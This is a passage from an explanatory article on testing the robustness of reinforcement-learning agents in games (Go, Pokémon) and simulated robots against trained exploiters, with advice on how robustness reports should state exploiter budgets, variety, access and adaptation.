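League and PSRO agents were slightly harder to exploit than the baseline, but exploiters still beat them in at least 88% of games. Some of the differences are within the variation between seeds. Human players also found simple strategies that beat the trained agents fairly consistently.

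On the left side, the league agent is rated 600 points above the independent learner, which predicts that it would win about 97% of their games, but the two agents' results against exploiters differ by only two percentage points. On the right side, the league agent has the higher rating but did slightly worse against exploiters. The league also took about 14 times as many training steps.

When exploiters win nearly every game, the amount of training they need is a better way to compare agents than their final win rate. An agent that exploiters learn to beat after 100 million steps is more robust in practice than one they learn to beat after one million, even if both end up losing 95% of their games. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, but Tseng and colleagues use the compute needed to train a successful exploiter as one of their main measures of robustness.

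### Competitive Pokémon

In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team of six creatures, and the best way to play depends heavily on both teams. *VGC-Bench* trained agents with 1, 3, 10 or 30 possible teams, then trained exploiters against the highest-rated agent from each group. After 3 million steps, the exploiters won about 100% of games against all four.

According to the benchmark's ratings, the strongest agent with ten teams had trained by double oracle. The others had used self-play or fictitious play, and all four had started by imitating human players. Nash weights did not prevent exploitation here, but this result comes from one implementation with limited training, so it does not show what the method could achieve near convergence.

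The best agent with one team won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. But strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. In the benchmark, this top-rated agent also lost 83 of 100 games to an agent rated 51 points lower, a weakness its high rating did not show. An opponent trained to exploit it then did even better against it.

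### Why one kind of attacker is not enough

An exploiter can fail because its learning settings, such as the learning rate or the amount of random exploration, were poorly chosen. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied how much these settings matter in simulated robots. Their attackers slightly distort what the robot observes to make it act badly, rather than playing against it in a game. The problem of choosing settings is much the same, however, because these attackers also have to learn to defeat a fixed agent.

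They trained six kinds of defended agent and attacked each using the same method with 432 combinations of settings. They then listed the most damaging 5% of combinations for each defence, about 22 per list, and found little overlap between the lists. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another.

For their full evaluation, they trained 2,328 attackers per agent, using three attack methods. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The table shows results for two of the defences on a simulated walking robot. Each figure is the robot's reward under the most damaging attacker of that type, so higher is better.

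| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

This comparison shows how a narrow test can reverse a ranking. A tester who used only SA-RL would conclude that PA-ATLA was far more robust than Advis, while one who used only Robust SARSA would conclude the opposite. When each agent is judged by the attack that hurt it most, Advis does better, with a reward of 2,155 against 1,624. The exact gap is uncertain because the standard deviations were above 1,000, and Advis is the researchers' own method.

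Simple probability gives a sense of how many attackers are needed. If a share $q$ of the possible settings would produce a successful attacker, and the tester tries $n$ settings at random, the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If 5% of settings work, 30 attackers would all fail about 21% of the time. To reduce this chance below 5%, the tester needs 59 attackers, or 299 if only 1% of settings work. The calculation covers only the range of settings in the search, so no number of attackers can reveal a weakness that this type of attacker can't learn to exploit.

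Andam and colleagues also warn against averaging over attackers. In one comparison, the agent with the best average failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while another agent had no such failures. They recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over the most damaging few percent of attackers. The worst result is especially sensitive to luck when there are thousands of attackers, so each attacker needs many test episodes, and they used 1,000. Thorough testing takes a lot of computing time. Evaluating their six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot task.

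### What a credible report should state

A claim that an agent resisted its exploiters is hard to interpret without details of how hard anyone tried to beat it. Four details matter most:

- **Training budget.** The report should give the exploiter's training steps and compute, preferably also as a share of the agent's own. A graph of its score during training helps readers judge whether a longer run might have succeeded.
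- **Number and variety of exploiters.** This includes the learning methods, settings, starting points and random seeds, along with how many exploiters succeeded. The best exploiter's score should come from new matches.
- **Access and playing conditions.** Wang and colleagues' exploiter could run KataGo's network but not see its weights. An exploiter that can only play matches has a harder task. The agent's search budget belongs here too, because a program that is safe with 4,096 visits may be easy to beat with 512.
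- **Adaptation to the defence.** At least some exploiters should train against the final version of the agent, after every patch and round of extra training. With only the original exploiter, a test of KataGo's first defence would have reported no losses at all.
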